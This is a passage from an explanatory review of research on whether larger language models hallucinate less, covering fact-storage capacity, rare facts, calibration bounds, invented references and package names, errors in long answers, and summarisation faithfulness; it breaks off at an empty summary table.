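Lu and colleagues then extended a line fitted to triples from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. They estimated that memorising all of its roughly 15 billion triples in 100 epochs would take 1,000 billion non-embedding parameters, or about 67 per triple. That is more than 3,000 times the size of their largest model. When they checked a fitted line, they extrapolated to a model only eight times the size of the largest one used for the fit.

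The estimate also depends on training for 100 epochs. If capacity doubled between 100 and 1,000 exposures to each fact, as it did for Allen-Zhu and Li, 500 billion parameters would be enough, but training would take five times as much computation. Poor tuning could also inflate the estimate. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the most they say earlier studies tuned, the number of non-embedding parameters needed grew faster than the number of facts.

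Models of this size now exist. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 models with published parameter counts, from 135 million to 1,600 billion, on 1,311 factual questions of varying obscurity. Each tenfold increase in size raised the share of correct answers by about the same number of percentage points. In a similar set of 100 models with known release dates, newer models answered no more questions correctly than older ones of the same size, so better training methods don't seem to have made factual storage more efficient. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the total parameter count predicted factual knowledge better than the number in use, so the total is the right figure for a storage estimate.

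### Why a model needs so many exposures

A model with enough parameters can still fail to store a fact it has seen too rarely. In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, models went through a plateau of about 0.43 × N^0.81 training steps before learning anything about individuals, where N is the number of people. The plateau lasted roughly 750 steps for 10,000 people and 4,800 for 100,000. Facts seen during the plateau add almost nothing to what the model knows about any one person.

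If some people appear more often than others in the training data, the plateau ends sooner, but the model then learns facts about the rarest people more slowly. Zucchet and colleagues combined the benefits of uneven and even exposure by training first on a subset of the people and then on everyone, which increased the knowledge stored by the end of training.

Storage estimates cover only facts in the training data. Zucchet and colleagues observed that models began making confident errors about unseen people as soon as they learned about individuals, although they were less confident about unseen people than about those in the training data. Extra capacity for known facts therefore does not protect against false answers about unseen people.

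The estimates also assume that a model learns all the facts together. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a finished model on new people, its recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Lu and colleagues saw the same effect. A model trained only on book authors recalled 76% of them, but after further training on company longitudes it recalled none.

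### Applying the estimate to the knowledge-graph models

At 2 bits per parameter, the 1.61-billion-parameter model that Hron and colleagues trained could hold 3.22 billion bits. The table shows the capacity of each of their five models divided by the number of triples in the 1% sample and in the 10% sample.

| Non-embedding parameters | Bits available per triple, 6.5 million triples | Bits available per triple, 65 million triples |
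|---|---|---|
| 3.15 million | 1 | 0.1 |
| 25.2 million | 8 | 0.8 |
| 113 million | 35 | 3.5 |
| 403 million | 124 | 12 |
| 1.61 billion | 495 | 49 |

Apart from its markers, a triple has about ten tokens. If each token were chosen at random from a vocabulary of 256,000, storing it would take 18 bits, or about 180 bits for the triple. Real names and titles are far more predictable, so they need fewer bits. The largest model had 495 bits for each triple in the small sample, which was ample, and it would still have had enough at 1 bit per parameter.

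A lack of storage therefore can't explain why this model still got roughly 5% of answers wrong at temperature 1. Random sampling caused most of those errors, and longer training might have removed some of the others.

On the large sample, the same model had only 49 bits per triple, or about 5 for each of the ten tokens. That is probably close to what a triple needs, so this model was near its limit and the smaller ones were well past it. The figure of 67 parameters per triple from Lu and colleagues supports this, since it implies that a model needs about 430 million parameters to store the small sample and 4.3 billion to store the large one.

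Two things make the comparison less exact. First, Hron and colleagues trained their models to predict every token, including the subject's name, but tested them only on the object. Some of the 49 bits therefore store names, and the number depends on how predictable the names are and how many triples share a subject. Second, the table leaves out the embedding parameters, which would add some capacity.

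Second, the models saw each fact at most 200 times in the small sample and 20 times in the large one, while the 2-bit figure assumes 1,000 exposures. At 1 bit per parameter, the largest model would have only about 25 bits per triple on the large sample, and 20 exposures are too few to count on even that. Too little repetition can't fully explain the higher error rate on the large sample, because the rate was also higher when Hron and colleagues compared the two samples after the same number of epochs. But they trained on the large sample for at most 20 epochs, so we can't tell from their results whether 1.61 billion parameters would be enough to store 65 million triples with more training.

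## Carrying the result over from knowledge graphs to ordinary text

In the knowledge-graph experiment, larger models and more epochs lowered the hallucination rate on seen facts, and a larger set of facts raised it. Commercial models learn mostly from web pages, books and articles, which present facts differently. At least five differences could change the rate, some by raising it and others by lowering it.

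| | Triples from the graph | Ordinary text | Expected effect of text on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures per epoch | one for every fact | many for popular facts, one or a few for rare ones | lower for popular facts only |
| Wording | one form, the same in training and testing | many forms, seldom that of the question | higher for facts with a single wording, lower for facts with many |
| Facts that follow from others | few | many | lower where the model infers them, higher where it stores each separately |
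| False versions | none | common | higher |
| Examples of declining | none | few in pretraining, more in post-training | lower as a share of all answers |

### Popular facts get many exposures and rare facts get few

The models of Hron and colleagues needed at least 20 exposures to a fact to come close to their lowest error rate. In ordinary text, a fact stated in 20 documents gets that many exposures in a single epoch, but a fact stated in only one or two documents does not.

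Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in an early large-scale study, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM-176B, a 176-billion-parameter model from 2022, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The models were not instructed to decline to answer, so most of the remaining answers were false.

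The document counts overstate the number of exposures. The team read a sample of 300 documents and found that only a third contained enough information to answer the question, so ten documents amount to perhaps three exposures.

Kandpal and colleagues found that people given the relevant text did best on questions about rare facts, so these questions do not seem to be inherently harder. The team also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had lost many documents, which suggests that training on those documents had caused the higher accuracy.

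"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" estimates from the BLOOM results that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, although its introduction gives 10¹⁵. The larger figure comes from extending a fitted line to models more than five million times the size of the largest one measured, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

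Later work confirms that both rarity and model size matter. Li sorted questions into seven tiers of obscurity. Some questions in the hardest tier ask the model to name the subfield of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations and give one real piece of evidence, such as a paper title. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters can't answer these reliably. However, Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model missed and a weaker one got right, which would make accuracy appear to rise more consistently with size than it does.

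Rare facts also compete with popular ones for storage, and Lu and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* that models are more likely to memorize facts that appear more often in training. A text-trained model's hallucination rate therefore depends heavily on how obscure the questions are.

### Rewording helps less than a change of genre

In the graph experiment, the prompt exactly repeated the start of a training string, including its markers. People rarely word a question the way the training text worded the fact, so a model trained on text has to learn the fact in a way that lets it answer differently worded questions. This should raise the hallucination rate for facts that appear in only one wording and lower it for facts that appear in many.

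Earlier studies disagreed about whether rewordings help models learn facts. Allen-Zhu and Li raised the share of facts a model could recall from 9.7% to 96.6% by rewording biographies, but Chang and colleagues found that paraphrases made factual learning worse. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters.

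They took 36 research papers, court opinions and medical case reports that were too recent to be in the training data of OLMo-2, an open family of models. They continued the models' training for 100 steps, with the new documents in every batch. With small batches, a 7-billion-parameter model got better at drawing inferences from a document for about 20 verbatim exposures, then sharply worse as it overfitted. When they rotated through nine paraphrases as well, the model kept improving for about 40 exposures. Paraphrases slightly harmed a 1-billion-parameter model.

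Paraphrases helped less with larger batches, which mix in more unrelated text and so also limit overfitting. At a batch size of 256, verbatim repetition did nearly as well as paraphrasing on inference and slightly better on factual recall in two of the models. Allen-Zhu and Li had used a batch size of 96, and Chang and colleagues 2,048. Pretraining normally uses large batches, so paraphrase alone probably explains little of the advantage of popular facts.

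Popular facts also appear in different kinds of text, and imitating that variety helped more than paraphrasing. Lee and colleagues had a model rewrite each document as a textbook chapter, a blog post and a question-and-answer exchange, and kept the total number of training tokens constant. They resumed the original pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter model with a batch size of 1,024. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about facts in the documents rose from 34.3% to 37.2% with verbatim repetition, 37.5% with paraphrases, 40.3% with paraphrases and the new genres, and 42.3% with the new genres alone.

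These gains are modest, and picking an answer from a list is easier than producing one. When the same models had to complete a sentence, training on the new genres alone gave the right words a lower probability than verbatim repetition did. Training on a mixture of paraphrases and new genres worked best. The benefit was small at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size up to 32 billion, the largest size tested. The open web already contains such a mixture for popular facts, but not for a fact that appears only in a single obituary.

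### Reversed and derived facts take up their own space

Many statements in ordinary text follow from others. For example, if Trump is Ivanka's father, then Ivanka is Trump's daughter. A model that uses such relations could answer more questions from the same amount of memory, which would lower its hallucination rate. If it instead memorises every version separately, redundant text uses up capacity that could store other facts.

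Lu and colleagues tested this on their table of companies, with small models that they trained until memorisation levelled off. One model learned to give a detail, such as a company's legal representative, from the company's name, and to give the name from the detail. If the model could use one stored fact in both directions, this would be easier than learning forward facts for some companies and reversed facts for others.

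It was no easier. In both cases, the model memorised less than half the share of facts that it did when it learned one direction alone, so even with twice as many facts to learn, it memorised fewer in total. The same happened with derived facts. A model that had to learn the longitudes of companies and the differences between those longitudes did about as badly as one that learned the longitude differences between unrelated companies.

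The one exception was when two attributes of the same company were closely related, such as its type and the code for that type. The model then memorised more of both together than of each separately. The savings therefore seem to require facts that share a subject and run in the same direction.

Ordinary text thus requires more storage than a count of distinct facts suggests, which should raise the hallucination rate for a given number of facts. The evidence comes from models with 30 million and 41 million parameters that had to answer immediately. A large model that can reason before answering may work out a reversed fact that it has stored only in the other direction, and Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning reduced retrieval failures.

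### Training text contains falsehoods

Web pages often contradict each other, unlike the facts in the knowledge graph. Suppose a model's training text contains the right date for an event nine times and a wrong date once, and the model's probabilities match those frequencies. At temperature 1 the model gives the wrong date 10% of the time, and at temperature 0 it never does.

Training might conceivably filter out some errors by itself. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The study measured the probability a model gave to the correct solution, divided by the total probability it gave to that solution and every wrong one the error-generating program could have written. A model that only matches the frequencies in its training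 data scores 50%.

With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution 59% of the time, while smaller models showed no preference for it. When a single false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, models of every size preferred the correct solution between 43.5% and 48.8% of the time, and close to 50% once Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. In another experiment, with models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, the rate fell from about 55% to 43% when the choice of error followed a learnable pattern. Against a false rule of a different design, the correct solution was preferred 55.6% of the time, so some consistent errors survived less well than others.

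On this evidence, training weakly suppresses scattered errors but does little to correct a misconception that many documents share. Mathematics should also be a favourable case, because correct solutions follow rules that a model can learn. No rule distinguishes a person's true date of birth from a wrong one, so a model can rely only on how often each date appears and perhaps on the kind of document it appears in.

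### Why a calibrated model makes things up

Ordinary text also leaves out many facts that people ask about. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved a lower bound on how often a model invents such facts. Kalai and colleagues later extended the bound to questions about facts such as birthdays.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. In the theorem, a language model is calibrated if the claims it generates with a given probability occur, on average, with that frequency in ordinary text. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration.

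For at least 99% of possible training sets, the theorem gives

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n

The hallucination rate here is the share of false claims in what the model generates without a prompt. M is the number of facts that appear exactly once in training, divided by n, the number of training documents. F is the number of true facts, and H is the number of plausible falsehoods of the same kind. Miscalibration runs from 0 for a calibrated model to 1.

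The proof has three steps. First, M is Turing's estimate of the chance that the next fact in fresh text will be new. Second, a calibrated model must assign unseen claims a total probability close to the rate at which they appear in fresh text, which is about M. Third, the model can't distinguish true unseen claims from false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

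Suppose a million documents record who ate what for lunch, and half of them contain a fact that appears nowhere else, so M is 50%. If there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact, the last two terms are 0.03% and 0.7%, and a perfectly calibrated model would invent at least 49% of the lunches it describes.

The theorem covers only arbitrary facts, which a model can't deduce from other facts or rules. It assumes that documents are independent samples from a source that doesn't change, that each contains at most one fact, and that every stated fact is true. It also assumes that, after training, all unseen claims are equally likely to be true, although Kalai and Vempala prove weaker versions that relax this. Some of these assumptions favour the model, since errors in the data or a misleading prompt would normally produce more hallucination. Others may not, and Kalai and Vempala concede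 that documents with several facts might make hallucination rarer. The assumption that unseen claims are equally likely would also fail if some people's lunches were predictable.

The bound doesn't depend on the architecture or the number of parameters, so it still applies to larger models. More text may not help either, because when a few items are very common and most are rare, as with words, the share of items that appear exactly once often stays constant as the sample grows.

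This bound doesn't explain the 5% error rate in the graph experiment, which was measured on facts the models had seen. A model trained on text makes both kinds of error.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem on very simple models that choose each item in a list based only on the item before it. They trained the models on facts about films, such as the actor, director and year. As the share of facts that appeared exactly once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This increase was half as steep as it would be for a perfectly calibrated model, which fits the theorem because the models also became less calibrated as facts that appeared once became more common.

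The bound doesn't apply to a model that declines every question it is unsure about. Pretraining discourages declining, because writers seldom admit that they don't know something, but post-training can teach it. Kalai and Vempala regard post-training as trading calibration for fewer hallucinations, and note that GPT-4 became less calibrated on a multiple-choice test after post-training. The theorem therefore doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable, although tests that reward guessing give developers little reason to teach a model to decline.

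Miao and Kearns deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating some of the training examples. With T5-Small, an older Google model, they repeated 5% of a set of invented biographies ten times in the last stage of training, and hallucination in freely generated text fell by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas without the repetition it would have kept improving slowly.

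In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, repeating facts in the last stage increased hallucination, and repeating them in the first stage reduced it by only 8% to 10%. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may generate the repeated facts too often. If so, some of the improvement may come from the model making a narrower range of claims, much as a lower temperature raises precision but lowers recall.

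### A formula for model size and topic frequency

Kalai and Vempala suspected that models invent references to books and articles because of limited model capacity. They did not expect their theorem to explain these errors, because few references should occur exactly once in training. Most publications appear in several places, such as other papers' reference lists and their writers' own web pages. A later study of references supports their suspicion, since it found that errors depended strongly on model size.

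In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They used the number of works in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to measure how much has been written on each topic. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. The prompt asked for only the list, which left the models little room to decline. The models produced 8,913 references.

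The automated service SourceVerify searched for each reference and compared its title, identifier, authors, year and venue with the records it found. Each field counts as +1 if it matches, 0 if the service can't confirm it and −1 if the records contradict it. The reference's score is the weighted average of the fields present, or zero if that average is negative. A reference with the right title, authors and year but the wrong journal, and no identifier, scores 0.6. Smith and colleagues multiplied this score by a rating of the reference's relevance to the topic and called the result "quality".

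The quality score also drops when a reference names a real paper but gets a detail wrong, so subtracting it from one does not give the hallucination rate. In a manual check, nearly all of the references that the service could not verify turned out to be fabricated, so their share of all references is a more direct measure. That share was 42% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 13% for the version with 405 billion.

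They fitted a formula to the results for 16 models from four families. All 16 are dense, which means that they use all their parameters for every token:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in the model, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The paper gives no unit for P, but the coefficients only make sense if P is in billions. If P were the full count of 8,000,000,000, the formula would give an 8-billion-parameter model a quality of almost exactly 1 on every topic, but Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32.

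For a topic with 10,000 works, log₁₀ S is 4. With 8 billion parameters, log₁₀ P is 0.90, the sum in the brackets is −2.01, and the predicted quality is 0.12. With 405 billion parameters, log₁₀ P is 2.61, the sum is 0.51, and the predicted quality is 0.62. The table gives the same calculation for other model sizes and topics.

| Parameters | 32 works | 10,000 works | 1 million works |
|---|---|---|---|
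| 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

The ratio of the two coefficients determines how much larger a model must be to make up for a topic's rarity. A topic with a tenth as many works needs a model about 2.0 times as large (10^(0.46/1.48)) for the same quality.

The references fit this pattern. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model recalled more of the less-cited literature. The smallest models mostly filled in a template. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B, a model from Alibaba, used only 62 first-author surnames across 236 references, and an author called Smith appeared under all 24 topics.

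Size and topic frequency together explain 60% of the variation across models and topics, and the rest comes from other causes. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B have the same number of parameters, but average quality was 0.32 for Llama and 0.05 for Qwen. The formula is therefore better for estimating the effect of a change in size than for predicting how a particular model will do.

Applying the formula to much larger models is also risky. Smith and colleagues estimate that a quality of 0.90 on the rarest topic, with 32 works, would take about 50 trillion parameters, but the published coefficients give about 33 trillion. A quality of 0.90 requires the sum in the brackets to be 2.20, so log₁₀ P must be (2.20 + 5.19 − 0.69)/1.48, or 4.52. Rounding of the coefficients could raise the result to about 35 trillion at most, so it doesn't account for the difference.

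The statistical uncertainty is larger than that gap. Changing only the coefficient of log₁₀ P by one standard error puts the answer anywhere from 18 trillion to 66 trillion parameters. All these figures are far above the 405 billion parameters of the largest model in the fit. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, close to the formula's prediction of 0.91, but 0.43 on the rarest topic, where the formula predicts 0.56. Unlike the 16 models in the fit, it uses only some of its parameters for each token, and such models tended to score below the formula's predictions.

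The study is correlational. Smith and colleagues could not see any model's training data, and newer models often differ from older ones in both size and data quality. The number of works on a topic is also an ambiguous measure. When a topic has more works, there are more facts to learn, its best-known papers are probably repeated more often, and the model has more papers from which to choose ten.

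Matthew Smith, one of the authors, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. The other four authors checked the service against 301 human ratings, none of them his, and it agreed with 94% of them. In all 17 disagreements, the service had failed to confirm a real paper, so its mistakes make the models look slightly worse than they are.

The formula and the graph experiment, where adding facts raised the hallucination rate, can both hold because they tested different things. Hron and colleagues added facts to the whole training set and tested the models on all of them, whereas Smith and colleagues compared topics within each model's fixed training data and asked for only ten references on each. A model can get better at naming ten real papers on a topic while recalling a smaller share of the papers mentioned in its training data.

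## Testing whether scale reduces other kinds of hallucination

Larger models recall more of the facts in their training data, including rare ones, and invent fewer scholarly references. But many hallucinations are not failures to recall a fact. A model may invent a software package when a programmer asks for one that doesn't exist, or add claims to a summary that aren't in the article. Some of these errors become much rarer as models grow, while others hardly change.

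### Requests for things that do not exist

Public registries list every published software package, so researchers can confirm that a package name is invented. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, relied on this to write 270 flawed programming requests. They gave the requests to 17 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), ranging from 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters.

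Some requests are impossible in theory, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly while using a fixed amount of memory. Others name something plausible that doesn't exist, such as a Rust package called serde_ultra. A response counted as a hallucination if it relied on something that doesn't exist or can't work, even if the model warned the user before writing the code. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded the responses and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138. The rates below are shares of all requests of each type.

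| Model size | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible but nonexistent names | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The rank correlation between size and hallucination rate was −0.71 for theoretical impossibilities. For plausible names it was −0.47, which could be chance with only 17 models (p = 0.059).

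This difference is likely because many textbooks and articles explain a famous impossibility result, so a model can learn it and apply it to a new request. Hardly any text mentions that a particular package doesn't exist. To reject an invented name, a model must have learned the real names well enough to detect that the invented one isn't among them, and Guo and Li's theorem implies that rejecting nearly all false statements takes a lot of memory. Misspellings are much easier to detect. Across all models, the hallucination rate was 14% for misspelled names of real packages and 94% for well-spelled fictional JavaScript packages.

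DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, hallucinated on all 22 requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. When asked about one called dotenv-vault-lite, it gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Such answers are dangerous because an attacker can register the invented name, and anyone who follows the instructions then installs the attacker's code.

The size groups also differ in age and numerical precision. The four smallest models date from 2023 or 2024, and the five largest from 2025 or 2026. Dasu and colleagues ran every model of up to 32 billion parameters with its weights rounded to 4 bits, and the larger ones at full precision. Allen-Zhu and Li found that such rounding sharply reduces how much a model can store, so the rounding may have made the smaller models look worse.

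Two models from OpenAI, gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B, allow a closer comparison because they share a training recipe. Both hallucinated on 46% of all requests. The larger model hallucinated slightly less often on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) and about as often on plausible names (80% against 79%). This comparison may understate the effect of size, because the larger model has 5.6 times as many parameters in total but uses only 1.4 times as many for each token.

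By contrast, the larger version of Qwen2.5-Coder hallucinated less, on 37% of requests with 32 billion parameters compared with 69% with 7 billion. Both versions date from 2024 and ran at 4-bit precision, so neither age nor quantization explains the difference.

MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, was the only model to do much better on plausible names. It hallucinated on 31% of them, and on 50% of the JavaScript and Rust packages. It reasons at length before answering, and it used up its output limit without answering on 28 of 361 prompts, some of them solvable. With eight times the limit, it still failed to answer five of the 28.

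Models also hallucinated more often on requests framed as internal documentation (64%) than on those framed as a quick question (44%). Differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, while differences between models explained only 15%. A benchmark with a different mix of requests could therefore give quite different percentages.

### Errors that build up in long answers

A model generates each sentence of a long answer based partly on the sentences before it, so an early mistake can lead to others. Chakrabarti (2026) argues in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that this problem grows with model size, making bigger models less reliable.

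The study covers 11 models from three families, with up to 32 billion parameters. A Claude model with web search split each answer into separate claims and checked whether it could find support for them. Chakrabarti then estimated the share of unsupported claims at the start of an answer, p₀, and at the end, p₁. The measure of unreliability is the relative rise:

(p₁ − p₀)/p₀

This measure depends heavily on the starting rate. A rise from 10% to 25% counts as a 150% increase, while a rise from 60% to 75% counts as only a 25% increase, although both add 15 percentage points.

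The table shows results for the Qwen3 family on LongFact++, a set of open-ended factual prompts. The last two columns follow from the first two results, because the final rate equals the starting rate multiplied by one plus the relative rise.

| Parameters | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise | Implied rate at the end | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% | 9 |
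| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% | 19 |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% | 23 |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% | 20 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% | 15 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% | 17 |

The largest model is still the most accurate at the end of an answer. Its rate of unsupported claims there is less than half the smallest model's starting rate. These implied rates are approximate, because Chakrabarti estimated the starting rate with a straight-line fit and the relative rise with a logistic fit. But the average rate over whole answers, which needs neither fit, also falls, from 63% for the smallest model to 25% for the largest.

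From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the rise in percentage points does not tend to grow with model size, and the relative rise grows mainly because the starting rate shrinks. Chakrabarti replies that the logistic fit finds a significant decline in accuracy in nearly every case. This establishes that accuracy falls as an answer goes on, but not that it falls faster in larger models. The fitted slope increases from 0.40 at 0.6 billion parameters to 1.00 at 4 billion, but changes little after that (0.98, 0.81 and 1.14).

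The argument is stronger on WildHallucinations, where the prompts concern things that real users had asked chatbots about. At the start of an answer, 45% of the largest Qwen3 model's claims are unsupported, compared with 89% of the smallest model's. The implied rates at the end are about 85% and 92%, so the gap shrinks from 44 points to about 7, though this result is based on only 48 subjects. On a third benchmark, of biographies, the larger model remains far more accurate, with about 45% unsupported claims at the end compared with 99% for the smaller one. Size does not make answers less accurate in any of these tests, but the accuracy of a large model's first few claims can be a poor guide to the accuracy of its last.

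Chakrabarti also measured how often one unsupported claim follows another, using only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. The smallest model's next claim was unsupported 74% of the time after a supported claim and 80% of the time after an unsupported one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 29% and 50%. The claim that errors "snowball" faster in bigger models is based on the ratio of the two rates, which rose from 1.08 to 1.71. But both rates fell, and the difference between them stayed at 20 or 21 percentage points from 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters.

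One error need not cause the next. A model may simply have reached a part of the topic that it knows badly. To test for causation, Chakrabarti compared each model with a stronger one as it wrote. For every candidate token x, the disagreement is

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

where p_M is the model's probability for the token and p_O is the stronger model's. Wherever the two models diverged enough, Chakrabarti changed the model's probabilities to reduce the variance of δ while keeping its mean fixed. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% in six models.

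The experiment shows that choices at a limited number of tokens affect the text that follows. But the procedure uses the stronger model throughout, so some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge rather than from stopping early errors from causing later ones. Chakrabarti presents the result as an upper limit on what such control could achieve, not as a usable method.

In the same study, semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between repeated answers, was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first one in a run. In the 8-billion-parameter model, for example, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167. The follow-on claims were nearly four times as common, at 10,900 against 2,858. A detector that flags high entropy would therefore give weaker warnings for most of the errors. How many it would miss also depends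 on the entropy of supported claims. Chakrabarti leaves a direct comparison of detectors on follow-on claims to future work.

The automated checker labeled all these claims, and Chakrabarti has not yet compared its labels with human judgments. The tests also exclude models that reason before answering.

### Contradicting a supplied source

Summarization tests whether a model sticks to a given text. Very small models do this badly. According to *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025), Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters wrote unfaithful summaries for 64% to 83% of documents across three datasets of news and chat conversations. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the range was 17% to 30%. In the chat dataset, 43% of the tokens in the smaller model's unfaithful summaries were hallucinated, compared with 23% for the larger model.

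Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, found a smaller and less regular improvement in the Qwen2.5 family. An automatic scorer flagged 45% of summaries as hallucinated at 0.5 billion parameters, 46% at 1.5 billion, 35% at 3 billion and 32% at 7 billion. However, the scorer was poor at this task, catching only 32% of the hallucinated summaries in a separate test with known labels.

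Above a few billion parameters, larger models do not clearly hallucinate less. The company Vectara sells a hallucination detector and uses it to rank models on how faithfully they summarise. On the original version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model hallucinated in 2.7% of its summaries, the 14-billion model in 2.2% and the 32-billion model in 2.8%. The rates for Gemma 3 were 2.8% with 12 billion parameters and 3.0% with 27 billion. The documents were short, and many models had reached similarly low rates, so the test could hardly have shown an advantage for larger ones.

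In late 2025, Vectara introduced a harder summarisation test with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a model built to be fast and cheap, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3% of its summaries. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and most capable model, had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and gpt-oss 120B all exceeded 10%. These rates exclude articles that a model declined to summarise.

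Size may not be the cause. Google doesn't publish its models' parameter counts, and the large models with high rates reason before answering. Vectara instructs models not to infer anything or use outside knowledge, and a model that reasons at length may be more likely to do both. It could then add a true statement that the article doesn't support, which this test counts as a hallucination. A fair test of size would compare models from one family on the harder articles, with reasoning switched off.

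### Falsehoods learned from the training data

The best-known case of larger models doing worse is TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark by Lin, Hilton and Evans that Chakrabarti cites as a precedent. Its 817 questions invite answers based on common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. Within one family of models, the version with 6 billion parameters was 17% less truthful than the one with 125 million. Larger models imitate their training text more closely, including the misconceptions it contains.

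This pattern did not always hold in later models. In their 2022 paper on compute-optimal training, Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher on a multiple-choice version of the test. Chinchilla was the smaller model but had trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 43.6% to Gopher's 29.5% with no worked examples in the prompt, and 66.7% to Gopher's 43.7% with ten. Chinchilla also predicted text better than Gopher, so a model can imitate its training data more closely without repeating more misconceptions.

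According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the pretrained GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but GPT-4 was much better after post-training on human feedback. This fits Krestnikov's finding that pretraining does little to correct an error that follows a consistent pattern.

These results show that the 2021 trend doesn't hold in general. They don't isolate the effect of size in current models, because developers have changed the training data and post-training along with the number of parameters. The questions have also been public for five years, so a recent model may have been trained on the answers.

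### Known facts answered wrongly

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues showed in 2024 that changing a prompt can make a model incorrectly answer questions it usually gets right. In a follow-up, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues asked whether models are also sure of these wrong answers.

They selected known questions as in the earlier study and put them after a short introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project. By their counts, the models now answered between 2% and 20% of the known questions wrongly, depending on the model, dataset and introduction. The team counted an answer as certain if its certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were certain by this measure. For example, Mistral-Instruct named J.K. Rowling as the publisher of a Harry Potter book, with a probability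 of 0.99.

The same questions produced these confident errors under two different introductions far more often than chance would predict. Because the model was confident, methods that make it decline when it is uncertain missed many of these errors. Simhi and colleagues did better with a method based on a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

Some answers counted as errors may be correct. The team graded answers by matching them to a single reference answer, then used simple rules to remove doubtful cases. Two of the six examples of confident hallucination that they print look defensible. One model said that Molly Parker played the mother in *Lost in Space*, which is true of the 2018 remake, while the reference answer is the actress from the 1960s series. Another gave "species richness" as the measure of how many species live in an area, which is the standard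 term.

The study provides little evidence about scale. Its only comparison of model sizes is between the 9-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and it measures how certain the models were when they were wrong, not how often they were wrong. The larger model was about as certain as the smaller one, or slightly more so. The results of Calderon and colleagues suggest that such errors could make up a larger share of all errors in larger models even as they become rarer.

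### Effect of scale by kind of error

| Kind of error | Effect of a larger model | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
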